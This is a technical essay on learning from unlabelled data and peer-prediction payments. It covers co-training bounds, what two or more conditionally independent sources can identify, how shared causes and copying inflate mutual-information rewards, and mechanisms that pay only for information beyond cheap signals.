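The allowance for sampling error depends on how many bits it takes to write down both predictors. If they take 1,000 bits in total, estimating the disagreement to within five percentage points requires roughly 140,000 unlabelled cases for each possible answer. The investor then needs only a few labelled cases to find out which answer is which.

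This theorem also lets predictors abstain, and it counts only their errors on the cases they answer. This helps with a rule that rarely applies but is always right when it does, because its overall error rate would be close to chance if it had to guess on all the other cases.

### Weakening the independence assumption

The yes-or-no bound can hold without full independence. Two yes-or-no predictors disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong, so

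$$P(F\neq G)=P(F\text{ wrong})+P(G\text{ wrong})-2\,P(\text{both wrong})$$

It follows that F's error rate is at most the rate of disagreement exactly when F is right on at least half of the cases that G gets wrong. In the coin example, independence means that Alice and Bob are both wrong on 4% of tosses, but the bound would still hold if they were both wrong on as many as 10%. It fails for two copies of an imperfect predictor, since they share every mistake.

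Abney (2002) proved a result of this kind in *Bootstrapping*. As Sarkar and Haffari describe it, he measures how much one predictor's answer changes the probability of the other's once Y is known. The bound is unchanged as long as this dependence stays below a threshold, which depends on how often each predictor gives its less common answer for that value of Y. The condition concerns only the two predictors' answers, so the views may share information that neither predictor uses. However, the investor can't verify the condition from unlabelled data, because she would have to know which answers were mistakes.

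Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, ask what co-training needs if it works in rounds. In their model, each predictor is either confident that a company will succeed or has no opinion. When only one predictor is confident about a success, the other can learn from that case. Expansion requires that there always be enough of these cases. Among successes, and for any pair of confident regions, the probability that exactly one predictor is confident must be at least a fixed fraction ε of the probability that both are or the probability that neither is, whichever is smaller.

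This is much weaker than independence. Suppose the features sort successful start-ups into many equally common kinds, the surveys sort them into the same number of kinds, and each kind of features occurs with only three kinds of survey. The sources are then strongly dependent even among successes, because knowing the features narrows the survey to three kinds. But if a learner treats each kind as having a single label, it can use one labelled company to label that company's kind of features, then the three kinds of survey that occur with it, then the other kinds of features that occur with those surveys. If the pairing is random, repeating these steps will very probably label every kind.

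Under independence, the other predictor can learn about nearly all successes in one step from a small confident region in one view. Balcan and colleagues show the same under weak dependence, so neither condition explains why the algorithm needs multiple rounds. Under expansion it may need many rounds, and the number in their theorem is inversely proportional to ε.

In exchange, Balcan and colleagues assume that each view could decide the label alone and that neither predictor is ever confident and wrong. A learner that draws the smallest box around the known successes can meet the second assumption if the successes really do fill a box. Few practical learners are guaranteed to meet it, so they also analyse, less rigorously, what happens when a small fraction of cases connects successes to failures. At first the correct labels spread much faster than the wrong ones. Once most successes have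 labels, the wrong labels continue to spread among the failures, and accuracy falls. When successes and failures are equally common, accuracy peaks when the share of successes labelled as successes and the share of failures labelled as successes add to one. Simulations on artificial data showed the same rise and fall. Because accuracy eventually falls, an investor would probably need some labelled cases to know when to stop.

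Expansion is sufficient for their theorem but not strictly necessary, since a few regions that fail to expand may not matter if training never reaches them. *A New Analysis of Co-Training* (Wang and Zhou, 2010) treats the process as labels spreading over both views and gives a necessary and sufficient condition.

Another approach is to train a predictor of one view from the other and use labels only at the end. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (2020) analyses this method. The earlier start-up table shows why it works. The survey is favourable for 45% of failures and 85% of successes, so under conditional independence

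$$P(\text{favourable survey}\mid a)=0.45+0.40\,P(\text{success}\mid a)$$

where a is what the features show. Favourable features give a 71% chance of a favourable survey, which the formula converts into a 65% chance of success. Unfavourable features give 54%, which converts into 21%. The investor can learn to predict surveys from unlabelled companies and needs labelled ones only to estimate the two constants. For linear models, *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* proves that this conversion introduces no approximation error if the second view can distinguish all the values of Y. Neither view has to be able to decide the label alone.

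If the sources remain correlated once Y is fixed, the survey forecast contains an extra term for that correlation, and the conversion divides this term by 0.40 too. A shared cause that raises the survey forecast by 4 percentage points would therefore make the investor overestimate the chance of success by 10 points. The error grows in proportion to the departure from independence, and is larger when the survey depends only weakly on Y. A small violation therefore reduces accuracy only a little, unlike in the disagreement bounds, which have thresholds, but the investor still can't measure the violation without labels.

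### Rewarding varied answers

McAllester (2018), in *Information Theoretic Co-Training*, discourages constant predictors through the objective itself. One model reads the survey $X_B$ and outputs a symbol C from a fixed alphabet. Another reads the features $X_A$ and assigns a probability to each possible symbol. Training maximizes

$$H(C)-\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P_A(C\mid X_A)\big]$$

H(C), the entropy of the symbol, measures how unpredictable the symbol is to someone who hasn't seen the case. The second term is the average penalty for the other model's forecast of the symbol under the logarithmic rule. If the symbol never changes, its entropy is zero and the objective can't be positive. The f-mutual information gain instead discourages constant predictors by penalizing agreement across different cases.

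Like the gain, McAllester's objective can't exceed the Shannon mutual information of the sources in expectation, but different behaviour maximizes each. In the coin example, honest forecasts earn the full 0.096 bits under the gain. Under McAllester's objective, the score is at most 0.034 bits if Bob chooses his symbol at random according to his honest belief, 80% for one side and 20% for the other, because the randomness garbles his signal. The score reaches 0.096 bits if Bob always names the side his signal shows and Alice gives a 68% probability to the symbol for the side her own signal shows. McAllester saw this asymmetry when he trained the models on speech. One model chose its symbols almost deterministically, while the other gave uncertain forecasts of them.

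The models therefore forecast a symbol that they define themselves, not Y. McAllester aims to measure mutual information, so he assumes neither conditional independence nor a ground truth. An investor who wants forecasts of Y would have to add both assumptions and then work out what the symbols mean.

The entropy term did not stop 43 of the 64 symbols from dropping out early in training. It is also hard to calculate when the symbols are long strings of text. In that case, McAllester replaces it with the average penalty of a third model that predicts the string without seeing the features. This penalty is always at least the true entropy, so the objective can exceed the mutual information if the third model is poor, a problem the gain doesn't have.

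McAllester also had to deal with a shared cause. His two sources were nearby stretches of the same speech recording, so the models could have agreed by using the symbol to identify the speaker. He therefore calculated the entropy separately within each recording, where the speaker doesn't change. A symbol that only identified the speaker would then have zero entropy and add nothing to the score. A designer can use this correction only for a shared cause that she has thought of and can hold fixed.

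## What two sources leave undetermined

If the two sources are independent given some variable, forecasts of that variable earn the same maximum gain as forecasts of Y. Kong and Schoenebeck call every such variable a solution, Z. Y is a solution by assumption. The features are also a solution, because someone who already knows a company's features can learn nothing more about them from the survey, which makes the two sources independent given the features. The survey is a solution for the same reason. Predictors trained to maximize the gain may therefore learn to forecast something other than success.

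### Relabelled answers and noisy labels

In the mildest case, only the labels are undetermined, and a few labelled examples can fix them. In the coin example, the investor may not know whether Alice's answers are right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time. An investor who checks Alice's answers against the results of seven tosses and goes with the majority will pick the wrong direction only 3% of the time. The base rate can also identify the labels, because if only 5% of start-ups succeed, the rarer outcome must be success.

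A more harmful case is learning from noisy labels, where every training example has a label but some labels are wrong. Suppose the investor has one yes-or-no verdict per company instead of a full survey. As in the first start-up table, the verdict is favourable for 85% of successes and 45% of failures. The forecasts in both columns below maximize the gain.

| | Chance of success | Chance of a favourable verdict |
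|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 65% |
| Forecast from favourable features | 65% | 71% |
| Forecast from unfavourable features | 21% | 54% |
| Forecast from a favourable verdict | 65% | 100% |
| Forecast from an unfavourable verdict | 21% | 0% |
| Expected gain | 0.022 bits | 0.022 bits |

In the right-hand column, the predictors treat the noisy label as if it were the truth. An investor who relied on these forecasts and backed every company given a better than even chance of success would back all of them, including those whose true chance is 21%.

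Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge this ambiguity and conclude that only side information can remove it. One option is to restrict the candidate predictors to a class that contains the right forecast and no other maximizer. They mention linear regressions as a possible class, but this wouldn't work if the chance of success is a linear function of the features. The chance of a favourable verdict is a linear function of the chance of success, so it would be linear in the features too. Logistic regression could separate them, because a logistic curve runs from 0 to 1 and the chance of a favourable verdict stays between 45% and 85%. However, this relies on the investor having guessed the right curve.

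The noisy label causes this problem because it has as many possible values as Y. A predictor that gives probabilities for only two outcomes can't forecast which of a thousand possible surveys a company will get. This is why Kong and Schoenebeck expect the problem to go away when the sources are rich.

### Why counting equations is not enough

They expect the prior to be well-defined, with only one set of forecasts that reproduces K, because the equations outnumber the unknowns. If each source can take ten values and Y can take two, K gives 100 equations in only 21 unknowns: the base rate and ten forecasts from each source.

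The coin example shows what is wrong with this reason. If Alice is right with probability p, Bob is right with probability q, and the coin is fair, then

$$K=1+(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

when their signals agree, with a minus sign in place of the plus when they disagree. Only the product matters. If both are right 80% of the time, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If Alice is right 90% of the time and Bob 72.5%, it is 0.8 × 0.45, which is also 0.36. In both worlds they agree on 68% of tosses and earn 0.066 nats, and no amount of unlabelled data can tell the worlds apart.

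The difference matters when the investor combines their forecasts. If Alice's signal shows heads and Bob's shows tails, the correct probability of heads is 50% in the first world and 77% in the second. This combination of signals occurs on almost a third of tosses.

More signals don't help, as a short calculation from the K identity shows. Let $a_y$ and $b_y$ be the forecasts from the two sources for outcome y, and let $r_y$ be its base rate. Since forecasts and base rates each add up to one,

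$$K=\sum_y\frac{a_y b_y}{r_y}=1+\sum_y\frac{(a_y-r_y)(b_y-r_y)}{r_y}$$

Now choose a number t slightly above 1. Move every forecast from the first source away from the base rate by a factor of t, and move every forecast from the second source towards it by the same factor:

$$a'_y=r_y+t\,(a_y-r_y),\qquad b'_y=r_y+\frac{b_y-r_y}{t}$$

The two factors cancel, so K is unchanged for every pair of signals. The new forecasts still add up to one. The second source's forecasts remain valid because they have only moved closer to the base rate. The first source's forecasts could become invalid only by falling below zero, which a small enough t prevents if they all start at least some fixed distance above zero.

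The prior is therefore never well-defined when at least one source is never certain, however many possible signals there are. That source's forecasts can be made more extreme without changing K if the other source's forecasts shrink toward the base rate to compensate. Suppose that the base rate is 50%, that forecasts from the features range from 10% to 90%, and that forecasts from the survey range from 20% to 80%. The same values of K are consistent with forecasts from 0% to 100% for the features and from 26% to 74% for the survey.

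Statisticians had met this problem in medicine, where doctors may have several test results for each patient but no definitive diagnosis. Hall and Zhou (2003), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Component Distributions in a Multivariate Mixture*, analysed tests that are independent given whether the patient has the disease. Two positive-or-negative tests provide three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns (the share of patients with the disease and two error rates for each test), so two unknowns remain free. Hall and Zhou prove that two generally remain free however detailed the test results are, and that their values are limited only by the requirement that no probability be negative. One corresponds to the stretching factor t, and the other is the base rate, which the calculation above held fixed.

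*Identifying Finite Mixtures of Nonparametric Product Distributions and Causal Inference of Confounders* (2013) points out that two sources do determine a binary truth in the exceptional case where both are "pure". In the start-up example, each source would need some signals that prove success and others that prove failure, or signals that come arbitrarily close to proving each. Very detailed evidence might approach this, but the investor would then be calibrating all her forecasts on a handful of extreme companies.

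If Y and Z both have two values, two sources still determine how companies rank, except that the order may be reversed, because each source's forecasts of Z are a linear function of its forecasts of Y. An investor who wants to fund the ten most promising companies may need only enough labels to find out whether the order is reversed. She needs more labels to learn how promising the companies are. For example, telling whether Alice is right 80% or 90% of the time from her answers alone, with a 5% risk of error either way, would take about 130 labelled tosses.

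Counting unknowns and frequencies can also mislead when there are more than two sources. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) recounts an example by the statistician Leo Goodman in which the truth has three values and there are four yes-or-no sources. The distributions that the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many values of its 14 unknowns fit the same data, even though the possible answers have 15 independent frequencies.

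### Why honesty is still a best response

Human forecasters keep part of the guarantee. Suppose that Alice and Bob are both right 80% of the time and Bob reports honestly. If Alice reports 90% instead of 80%, s becomes 1.48 when they agree and 0.52 when they disagree. Her average payment is then

$$0.68\ln 1.48+0.32\ln 0.52=0.057$$

nats, compared with 0.066 for honesty. Exaggeration costs nothing only if Bob understates his own confidence by just the right amount, and an honest Bob doesn't.

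Honesty is strictly best here because the prior is stable. When Y has two values, stability requires only that each forecaster's honest forecasts vary. The focal guarantee also requires a well-defined prior, so it fails whenever one source can never rule out an outcome.

Alice reporting 90% and Bob reporting 72.5% is also a strict equilibrium, and it pays exactly as much as honesty. People may still choose honesty because it is simple and needs no coordination. But when a training procedure adjusts both predictors at once, neither is held fixed at honest reports. All equivalent pairs achieve the same gain, so where training ends up will probably depend on the starting point and the details of the procedure. If the investor already trusts one predictor, she can hold it fixed and train the other against it.

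### What a third source adds

A third forecaster, Carol, removes the ambiguity if her errors are independent of both Alice's and Bob's. Let m be twice a forecaster's accuracy minus one, so that it is 0 for guessing and 0.6 for an accuracy of 80%. If the coin is fair and each forecaster is equally accurate on heads and tails, the correlation c between two forecasters' answers is the product of their values of m. Three forecasters provide three such products, and dividing out the other two forecasters leaves

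$$m_1=\sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

Suppose that Carol is right 75% of the time, so her m is 0.5. Her correlation with both Alice and Bob is 0.30, and the correlation between Alice and Bob is 0.36. The formula gives Alice √(0.36 × 0.30/0.30) = 0.6, which is an accuracy of 80%. In the alternative where Alice is right 90% of the time and Bob 72.5%, Carol would have to be right 69% of the time to agree with Alice as often as before. She and Bob would then agree on 58% of tosses instead of 65%, and the investor can observe how often they agree without any labels.

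Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use this formula to combine rough labels from crowd workers and hand-written rules. If there are more than three sources, they apply it to every suitable group of three and average the results. The square root does not determine the sign, which is the relabelling problem again. They therefore assume that the sources are better than chance on average.

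If the two outcomes are not equally common, replacing correlations with covariances gives each source's accuracy up to a common factor that depends on the base rate. How often all three sources say yes together then supplies the missing information. Three yes-or-no sources give seven independent frequencies, as many as there are unknowns. Hall and Zhou prove that three sources determine the base rate and all the error rates, except for which outcome is which, provided that every pair of sources is related. Their theorem covers detailed signals as well as yes-or-no ones.

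When the truth has more than two possible outcomes, three sources are enough if the number of outcomes is known and, for each source, no outcome's distribution of signals is a weighted combination of the others', as Allman and colleagues prove. Yes-or-no sources can't meet this condition when there are three or more outcomes, so more of them are needed. Five are enough for three or four outcomes, except in a negligible set of cases. *Rates of Convergence of Maximum Smoothed Log-Likelihood Estimators for Semi-Parametric Multivariate Mixtures* (2025) cites the three-source condition as the basis for estimating such models. It also cites a result that two sources can reveal the number of outcomes if both meet the condition, but not the forecasts.

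Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, use three views to estimate a trained model's error on new data without labels. Their loss function must be a sum of one part for each view, plus a term that doesn't involve the label. From unlabelled cases, they estimate how often pairs and triples of these parts take high or low values together. They then solve for the average score each view gives to each possible answer when a particular answer is correct. The number of cases they need grows with the number of possible answers, but doesn't depend on how complicated the views are. It becomes very large when the model can barely tell two of the answers apart. For two views, they note that exact identification is impossible but upper bounds on the error are probably possible, which fits the disagreement bounds of Dasgupta and colleagues.

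An investor who knows the base rate can apply the same idea by training three predictors, one per source, to maximize the sum of the three pairwise gains. When Y has two values, stretching Alice's forecasts would require shrinking both Bob's and Carol's to keep K unchanged for her pairs with them, but that would change K for Bob and Carol. The only change that keeps K the same for all three pairs is to reverse the direction in which all the forecasts move from the base rate.

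An answer that can be determined in principle can still be hard to estimate. Hall and Zhou simulated three test results for each of 500 patients. When the results of healthy and sick patients overlapped heavily, their method estimated the share of sick patients poorly, and doubling the number of patients barely helped.

### Checking independence with four sources

Everything so far assumes that the sources are independent given Y. With two yes-or-no sources, the investor can't detect a violation of this assumption without outside information such as the base rate. Any table of their joint frequencies is consistent with the sources being independent given some yes-or-no variable Z, because Z could simply be the first source's answer. For example, if Alice and Bob are each right 70% of the time, but are both wrong on 14% of tosses instead of the 9% that independence would imply, they agree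 on 68% of tosses. Two independent forecasters who are each right 80% of the time would agree at the same rate.

Richer signals from two sources allow a partial test. If Y has two values, the formula for K above implies that K − 1 must be a function of the features alone times a function of the survey alone. If the estimated K clearly violates this, the sources are not conditionally independent given any binary variable. Even if K has this form, Z may be something other than success.

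Three yes-or-no sources can expose only gross violations, such as correlations for which the formula gives an m above 1. With four sources there are six correlations and, for a fair coin, only four accuracies to explain them. If the sources are independent given Y, then

$$c_{12}\,c_{34}=c_{13}\,c_{24}=c_{14}\,c_{23}$$

because each product equals $m_1m_2m_3m_4$. If four forecasters are each right 80% of the time and independent, all three products are 0.13. If the first two share so many mistakes that they agree on 84% of tosses, the first product rises to 0.24 and the others don't change.

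Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, turn this into a method for finding groups of dependent sources. They use covariances instead of correlations so that the outcomes need not be equally common. For each pair of sources, they add up the mismatches between these products over all choices of two other sources. A high total suggests that the pair shares something besides Y. They applied the method to a competition for detecting mutations in DNA, in which more than 100 programs from different laboratories had each classified over 100,000 cases. The organisers had released the true answers for one dataset, which showed strong dependence within groups of programs. Jaffe and colleagues computed the totals without using those answers and found much the same groups.

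The check can't detect that three of the four sources depend on the same hidden cause. Suppose three forecasters repeat a rumour with occasional errors and the fourth works independently. The three might have correlations of 0.64 with each other and 0.24 with the fourth. Each product is then 0.64 × 0.24, so all three products match. Jaffe and colleagues prove that this happens whenever three or more of the four share a single cause and are otherwise independent.

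If all the sources depend on Y only through one such cause, adding more of them doesn't help. The cause is itself a solution, and Jaffe and colleagues note that their model can't distinguish this case from independence given Y. The three-source formula would then estimate how well each source tracks the cause, which could be a rumour or a mistake in training data the sources share.

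## What the reward pays for when the sources share a cause

Kong and Schoenebeck concede that the reward also pays two forecasters who both judge start-ups by the chief executive's sex, which has no bearing on success. The payment can be large. If four in five chief executives are men, and both forecasters predict success exactly when the chief executive is a man, their reports share 0.72 bits of information per company, about 33 times as much as the two sources share in the first start-up table.

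A shared cause, S, is anything other than Y that makes both sources vary together, such as the chief executive's sex. Kong and Schoenebeck mention two ways to restore independence. The investor can redefine Y to include the chief executive's sex. The theorems then apply again, but to predictors that forecast sex as well as success, and the two forecasters earn as much as before. Alternatively, if she has noticed the shared information, she can remove it from one of the sources.

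### Splitting the reward in two

If the investor knew Y, she could calculate how much of the reward had nothing to do with it. Let A and B be the two reports. She would measure their mutual information among successes and among failures separately, and average the two figures according to how common each outcome is. The result is I(A;B|Y), the information the reports still share once Y is fixed. The rest of the reward is the term in brackets:

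$$I(A;B)=I(A;B\mid Y)+\big[I(A;Y)+I(B;Y)-I(A,B;Y)\big]$$

The bracket is the sum of the information about Y in each report, minus the information about Y in both together. It is positive when the reports repeat each other, so "overlap" is a reasonable name for it. Under conditional independence, the first term is zero, so the whole reward is overlap.

The overlap can't exceed the information that either report has about Y. This helps an investor who has a rough idea of how good her forecasters are. If she is sure that neither has more than 0.2 bits of information about Y, and their reward is 0.5 bits, at least 0.3 bits must come from a shared cause.

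Overlap can also be negative. In *Mutual Information, Synergy and Some Curious Phenomena for Simple Channels*, Kontoyiannis and Lucena study the same quantity with its sign reversed, which neuroscientists call synergy. In their most extreme example with yes-or-no variables, Y and the first report are independent fair coin tosses, and the second report is whether they match. Neither report alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it. The reward pays for information the reports share, and these two are independent of each other, so the reporters earn nothing for what they could work out together. The formula splits this zero into one bit of information that the reports share given Y and an overlap of minus one bit.

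For language models, the first term can be positive for several reasons. If both answers come from one model, their words are sampled separately, but any misconception the model has learned affects both. Two different models may have picked up the same misconception from text they both trained on. Models with no training data in common may still read the same prompt, and if it calls the founder a genius, both may lean towards predicting success. Finally, some cases are harder than others, which makes mistakes correlated even among reporters who share no model, training data or prompt.

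### Copying a common model

The coin example shows how large the effect can be. Y is again the result of a fair coin toss. Alice and Bob each have a private reading that is right 80% of the time, and both can consult a model whose output S is also right 80% of the time. The two readings and S are independent given Y. On each toss, each reporter copies S with probability c and otherwise reports their private reading.

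The two reporters always agree when both copy, and otherwise they agree on 68% of tosses, as two independent reporters would. Their overall rate of agreement is therefore 0.68 + 0.32c². The table gives the rewards in bits.

| Chance of copying (c) | Agreement | Reward | Shared given Y | Overlap | Accuracy inferred under independence | Information about Y in both reports together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
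| 0 | 68% | 0.096 | 0 | 0.096 | 80% | 0.461 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.205 | 0.040 | 0.165 | 86% | 0.391 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 | 100% | 0.278 |

Each reporter is right on 80% of tosses in every row. From the first row to the last, the reward rises more than tenfold while the organiser's information about Y falls by 40%. When both reporters always copy, the organiser has paid twice for the same 80%-accurate signal, and anyone who assumes independence will conclude that both reporters are perfect.

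The reward also encourages copying. If Alice copies on a share c of tosses and Bob copies on a share c′, they agree on 0.68 + 0.32cc′ of them. So if Bob copies at all, Alice earns more the more she copies. If he never copies, she earns the same whether or not she copies, but copying is probably less work.

A shared cause doesn't always leave the organiser with less information. Kontoyiannis and Lucena compare two independent observations with two that pass through the same intermediary. They prove that independent observations are never worse if every stage is equally likely to err in either direction. But in their example of disease testing, testing one person twice gives more information about whether the disease is present in a population than testing two people once each. The disease has a 50% chance of being present, in which case it infects 2% of people, and the test is wrong 10% of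 the time. Two positive results for the same person are 2.6 times as likely if the disease is present, whereas one positive result for each of two people is only 1.35 times as likely. Confirming a finding is therefore worthwhile when the signal is rare and the test is noisy.

Adding a third source doesn't solve the copying problem. Suppose Alice and Bob always copy, and Carol reports her own reading, which is right 80% of the time. The correlation between Alice and Bob is 1, and Carol's correlation with each of them is 0.36. The three-source formula gives Alice and Bob an accuracy of 100% and Carol one of 68%. An organiser who used these estimates would ignore Carol whenever she disagreed with the other two, which happens on 32% of tosses, even though she is right on half of those. If the organiser pays each reporter according to a randomly chosen partner, a copier earns 0.548 bits on average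 and Carol earns 0.096.

### When some cases are harder than others

Suppose instead that nobody copies, but half of the cases are easy and half are hard. Every reporter is right on 95% of the easy cases and 65% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. Their mistakes are independent once both Y and the difficulty are fixed. But a mistake by Alice suggests that the case is hard, which raises the chance that Bob is also wrong from 20% to 31%.

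Alice and Bob now agree on 72.5% of cases and earn 0.151 bits instead of 0.096, although neither is more accurate. An organiser who assumes independence would infer that both are right 84% of the time. With three such reporters, the three-source formula also gives 84% for each. The four-source check doesn't reveal the problem either, because all six correlations are 0.45, so the products match.

Difficulty also affects which cases are worth a reporter's effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment is agreement on the same question minus agreement across questions. If Bob works on every case, Alice can raise her agreement with him from 50% to 90.5% on an easy case by working instead of guessing, but only to 54.5% on a hard one. Effort therefore earns her nine times as much on an easy case as on a hard one. If she were paid for matching an answer key, it would earn three times as much, because her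 accuracy would rise by 45 percentage points on an easy case and by 15 on a hard one. Paying reporters for agreeing with each other therefore pushes effort towards easy cases much more than paying them for accuracy, which is a problem if the organiser hired experts for the hard cases.

She can correct for difficulty if she can sort the cases in advance. Agreement is 90.5% on easy cases and 54.5% on hard ones, and these rates imply the correct accuracies of 95% and 65%. But disagreement is often the first sign that a case is hard.

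### Honesty with full reports and short answers

A shared cause gives reporters no reason to misreport their raw evidence, because the data processing inequality holds however the reports are connected. Aznag and colleagues prove that any table of two reporters' answers could have come from both seeing the same signal perfectly and one of them then garbling it. The organiser can't tell from the table whether that signal was the truth or a rumour, but honesty is optimal either way.

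The guarantee applies when reporters can report everything they know. Suppose Alice can see S, which is right 80% of the time, and her own reading is now right 90% of the time. Bob always reports S. If Alice may report both S and her reading, she earns one bit, the most anyone can earn with Bob as a partner, so she loses nothing by being honest.

Now suppose she may only answer heads or tails. Her best guess is always her own reading, because it is more reliable than S. But it matches Bob's report on only 74% of tosses and earns 0.173 bits, whereas copying S earns a full bit. The scheme rewarded her for reporting all her evidence, but under this restriction it gives her almost six times as much reward for copying the less reliable source.

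Asking for forecasts instead of answers doesn't help. Suppose Bob reports 80% for the side S shows, and the organiser pays him and Alice by the single-task common ground mechanism. If S shows heads and Alice's reading shows tails, her honest forecast is a 31% chance of heads. This earns her −0.26 nats, while claiming certainty in heads earns 0.47. Averaged over all tosses, she earns 0.26 nats for honest forecasts and 0.47 for always claiming certainty in whatever S shows.

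Full reports solve the honesty problem, but most of the reward still comes from reporting S. If Alice and Bob each have a reading that is right 80% of the time and report it along with S, they earn 1.049 bits. Alice could leave out her reading and still earn one bit. If making the reading takes any effort, an extra 5% may not be enough to persuade her to do it. Full reports are also long, and long reports reach the limit McAllester and Stratos proved on how much mutual information can be certified from a sample.

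### Cheap signals and real checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, turn this into a general objection to peer prediction. In much of the earlier theory, each reporter gets a single signal about each object. In practice, a student grading an essay can also see its length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance, and someone can review a restaurant from its decor or a film from its trailer. These signals take almost no effort to observe and may have nothing to do with quality, but everyone sees them, so reporters can coordinate on them.

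Gao and colleagues prove that for every mechanism that works with any number of reporters from three upwards and needs no prior knowledge of how the signals are distributed, there is a setting in which all reporters would be better off reporting a low-effort signal than reading carefully and reporting honestly. In one such setting, the low-effort signal has the same joint distribution as the signal the organiser wants. Payments depend only on the reports, so the mechanism must pay the same for both signals, and reporters who use the low-effort one save the effort of reading carefully. Honest reporting may still be an equilibrium, but the reporters would together choose a different one.

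They then consider an organiser who can check some reports, as when a teaching assistant marks some of the essays in peer grading. The organiser can combine these checks with peer prediction by comparing a student's report with the assistant's if there was a check and with another student's if there wasn't. Or she can drop peer prediction and pay a fixed amount for every unchecked report.

Gao and colleagues prove that the first option needs at least as many checks as the second, even though it uses more information. Their result covers every suitable mechanism they knew of, under mild conditions on the low-effort signal and the payments. They require honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium under the first option and, under the second, to be each student's best choice whatever the others do.

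For example, suppose that essays are good or bad with equal probability, and that a student who reads carefully judges an essay correctly 80% of the time. Reading takes effort worth 0.06 to her. The low-effort signal is like a coin toss that everyone can see, and the assistant always judges correctly. All comparisons use Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment.

| | Careful reading | Cheap signal |
|---|---|---|
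| Payment when the assistant checks the report | 0.30 | 0 |
| Payment for comparison with a student who does the same | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Cost of effort | 0.06 | 0 |

If unchecked reports earn a fixed payment, careful reading is worthwhile once the chance of a check is above 20%, because 0.06/0.30 = 0.2. If peer prediction sets the payment for unchecked reports, students who all use the low-effort signal earn 0.50 whenever there is no check. The chance of a check must then be at least 61% for everyone reading carefully to pay more than everyone using the low-effort signal. The extra checks only offset the reward for coordinating that peer prediction created.

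How much this matters depends on whether reporters would coordinate. In the example, careful reading is an equilibrium even without checks, since someone who deviates alone to the low-effort signal earns nothing. An organiser who expects students to start out honest could therefore rely on peer prediction. Gao and colleagues note that people reported truthfully in some earlier experiments but colluded on uninformative answers in another. They also report that an earlier peer-grading system, which used random checks and gave a fixed payment when there was no check, worked well in a large class over three years.

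Checks need an evaluator whose judgement is better than the low-effort signal and independent of it. A teaching assistant who also marks by grammar would reward students for doing the same. Some questions have no such evaluator, which is why people use peer prediction.

Checks also cannot solve the copying problem in the coin example. S and a private reading are both right 80% of the time, so a check against the truth pays the same for either. Gao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the better signal is worth its cost when a check is certain to happen. Checks reward accuracy, but an organiser who can already see S wants to buy information that S lacks.

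### Paying for what the cheap signal lacks

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, reply to Gao and colleagues with a payment for this. They assume that people who have more expertise or make more effort know what the others believe. For example, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa. Experts know that the answer is Maine and that most people will say Florida, so the mechanism can ask them for both.

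Kong and Schoenebeck arrange the kinds of evidence in levels, from easiest to hardest to obtain. At each level, the mechanism pays a reporter for the mutual information between everything the reporter provides and another reporter's signal at that level, conditional on the other reporters' signals from easier levels. The organiser multiplies the payment at each level by a weight she chooses.

The main example is peer grading. Each essay has a length, a writing style and a quality. Half of the essays are long, and length is unrelated to the other two. In 80% of essays, the writing and the quality are either both good or both bad. Graders always judge the length correctly, and they judge the writing correctly 90% of the time and the quality 70% of the time.

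| What a grader reports | Mutual information with everything another grader reports (nats) | Mutual information with another grader's quality signal, given length and writing (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 |
| Length and writing | 0.9190 | 0.0041 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.9305 | 0.0115 |

Under the ordinary reward, three quarters of a careful grader's payment is for the length of the essay, which is unrelated to quality. A grader who has checked the length and the writing earns only 1.3% more by also judging the quality. In the right-hand column, judging the quality nearly triples the payment.

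Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honest reporting is a best response to any strategies the other graders use. If the weights are high enough that at least two graders find the most demanding work worthwhile, each grader also does best to put in as much effort as is worthwhile for her, provided she expects the others to do the same. The proof again uses the data processing inequality, which also holds when the organiser conditions on the signals that take less effort to obtain.

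An organiser with few tasks can group those on which the easily observed signals are the same and compare reports only within a group. In the coin example, she would use only the tosses for which S shows heads. Two reporters who always copy S say heads on all of them, so their reports match on the same toss and on different tosses alike, and they earn nothing. Two independent readers agree on 68% of these tosses and on 56% of pairs of different tosses, so they earn the difference, 0.12, under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment.

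With Shannon mutual information, the reward given S is 0.049 bits for independent readers, 0.008 for reporters who copy half the time and zero for those who always copy. This reverses the order in the earlier table.

It also solves the problem of the two forecasters who judge by the chief executive's sex. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that race, sex and other stereotypes can act as signals that take little effort to get. The investor can look up each chief executive's sex and pay only for the information the forecasts share beyond it, so the two forecasters earn nothing.

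### What conditioning requires

The reward for expertise is often small once the organiser has conditioned on everything that takes little effort to observe, so the weights must be large. In the peer-grading example, two of the ten graders can judge quality with an effort of 5, and the other eight need 10. The cheapest weights that induce the first two to judge quality are almost zero for length, 0.56 for writing and 424 for quality. Each of these two graders then earns 5, just enough to cover her effort, and the other eight do better by not grading at all. With a weight of 424, an error of 0.001 nats in estimating the quality term changes a grader's payment by 0.42, or about 8%.

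Copying also remains an equilibrium. If everyone else copies S, a lone reader earns nothing for what she learns beyond S, because no other report reflects it. Kong and Schoenebeck's condition on the weights ensures that at least two reporters are willing to do the harder work, but each must still believe that another will do it too.

The mechanism for small numbers of tasks requires everyone to know which signals take little effort to obtain. Reporters could defeat it by coordinating on something the organiser hasn't listed, such as the third letter of the third word, which is Kong and Schoenebeck's example. They also describe a version that learns how the signals rank. It asks reporters for the answers that take less effort as well as their own, and groups answers that have high mutual information. One group ranks above another if someone whose own answer is in the first can also supply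 an answer in the second. The theory for this version assumes an unlimited number of tasks. If it groups answers wrongly, honesty is still a best response, but the organiser may be paying for the wrong information.

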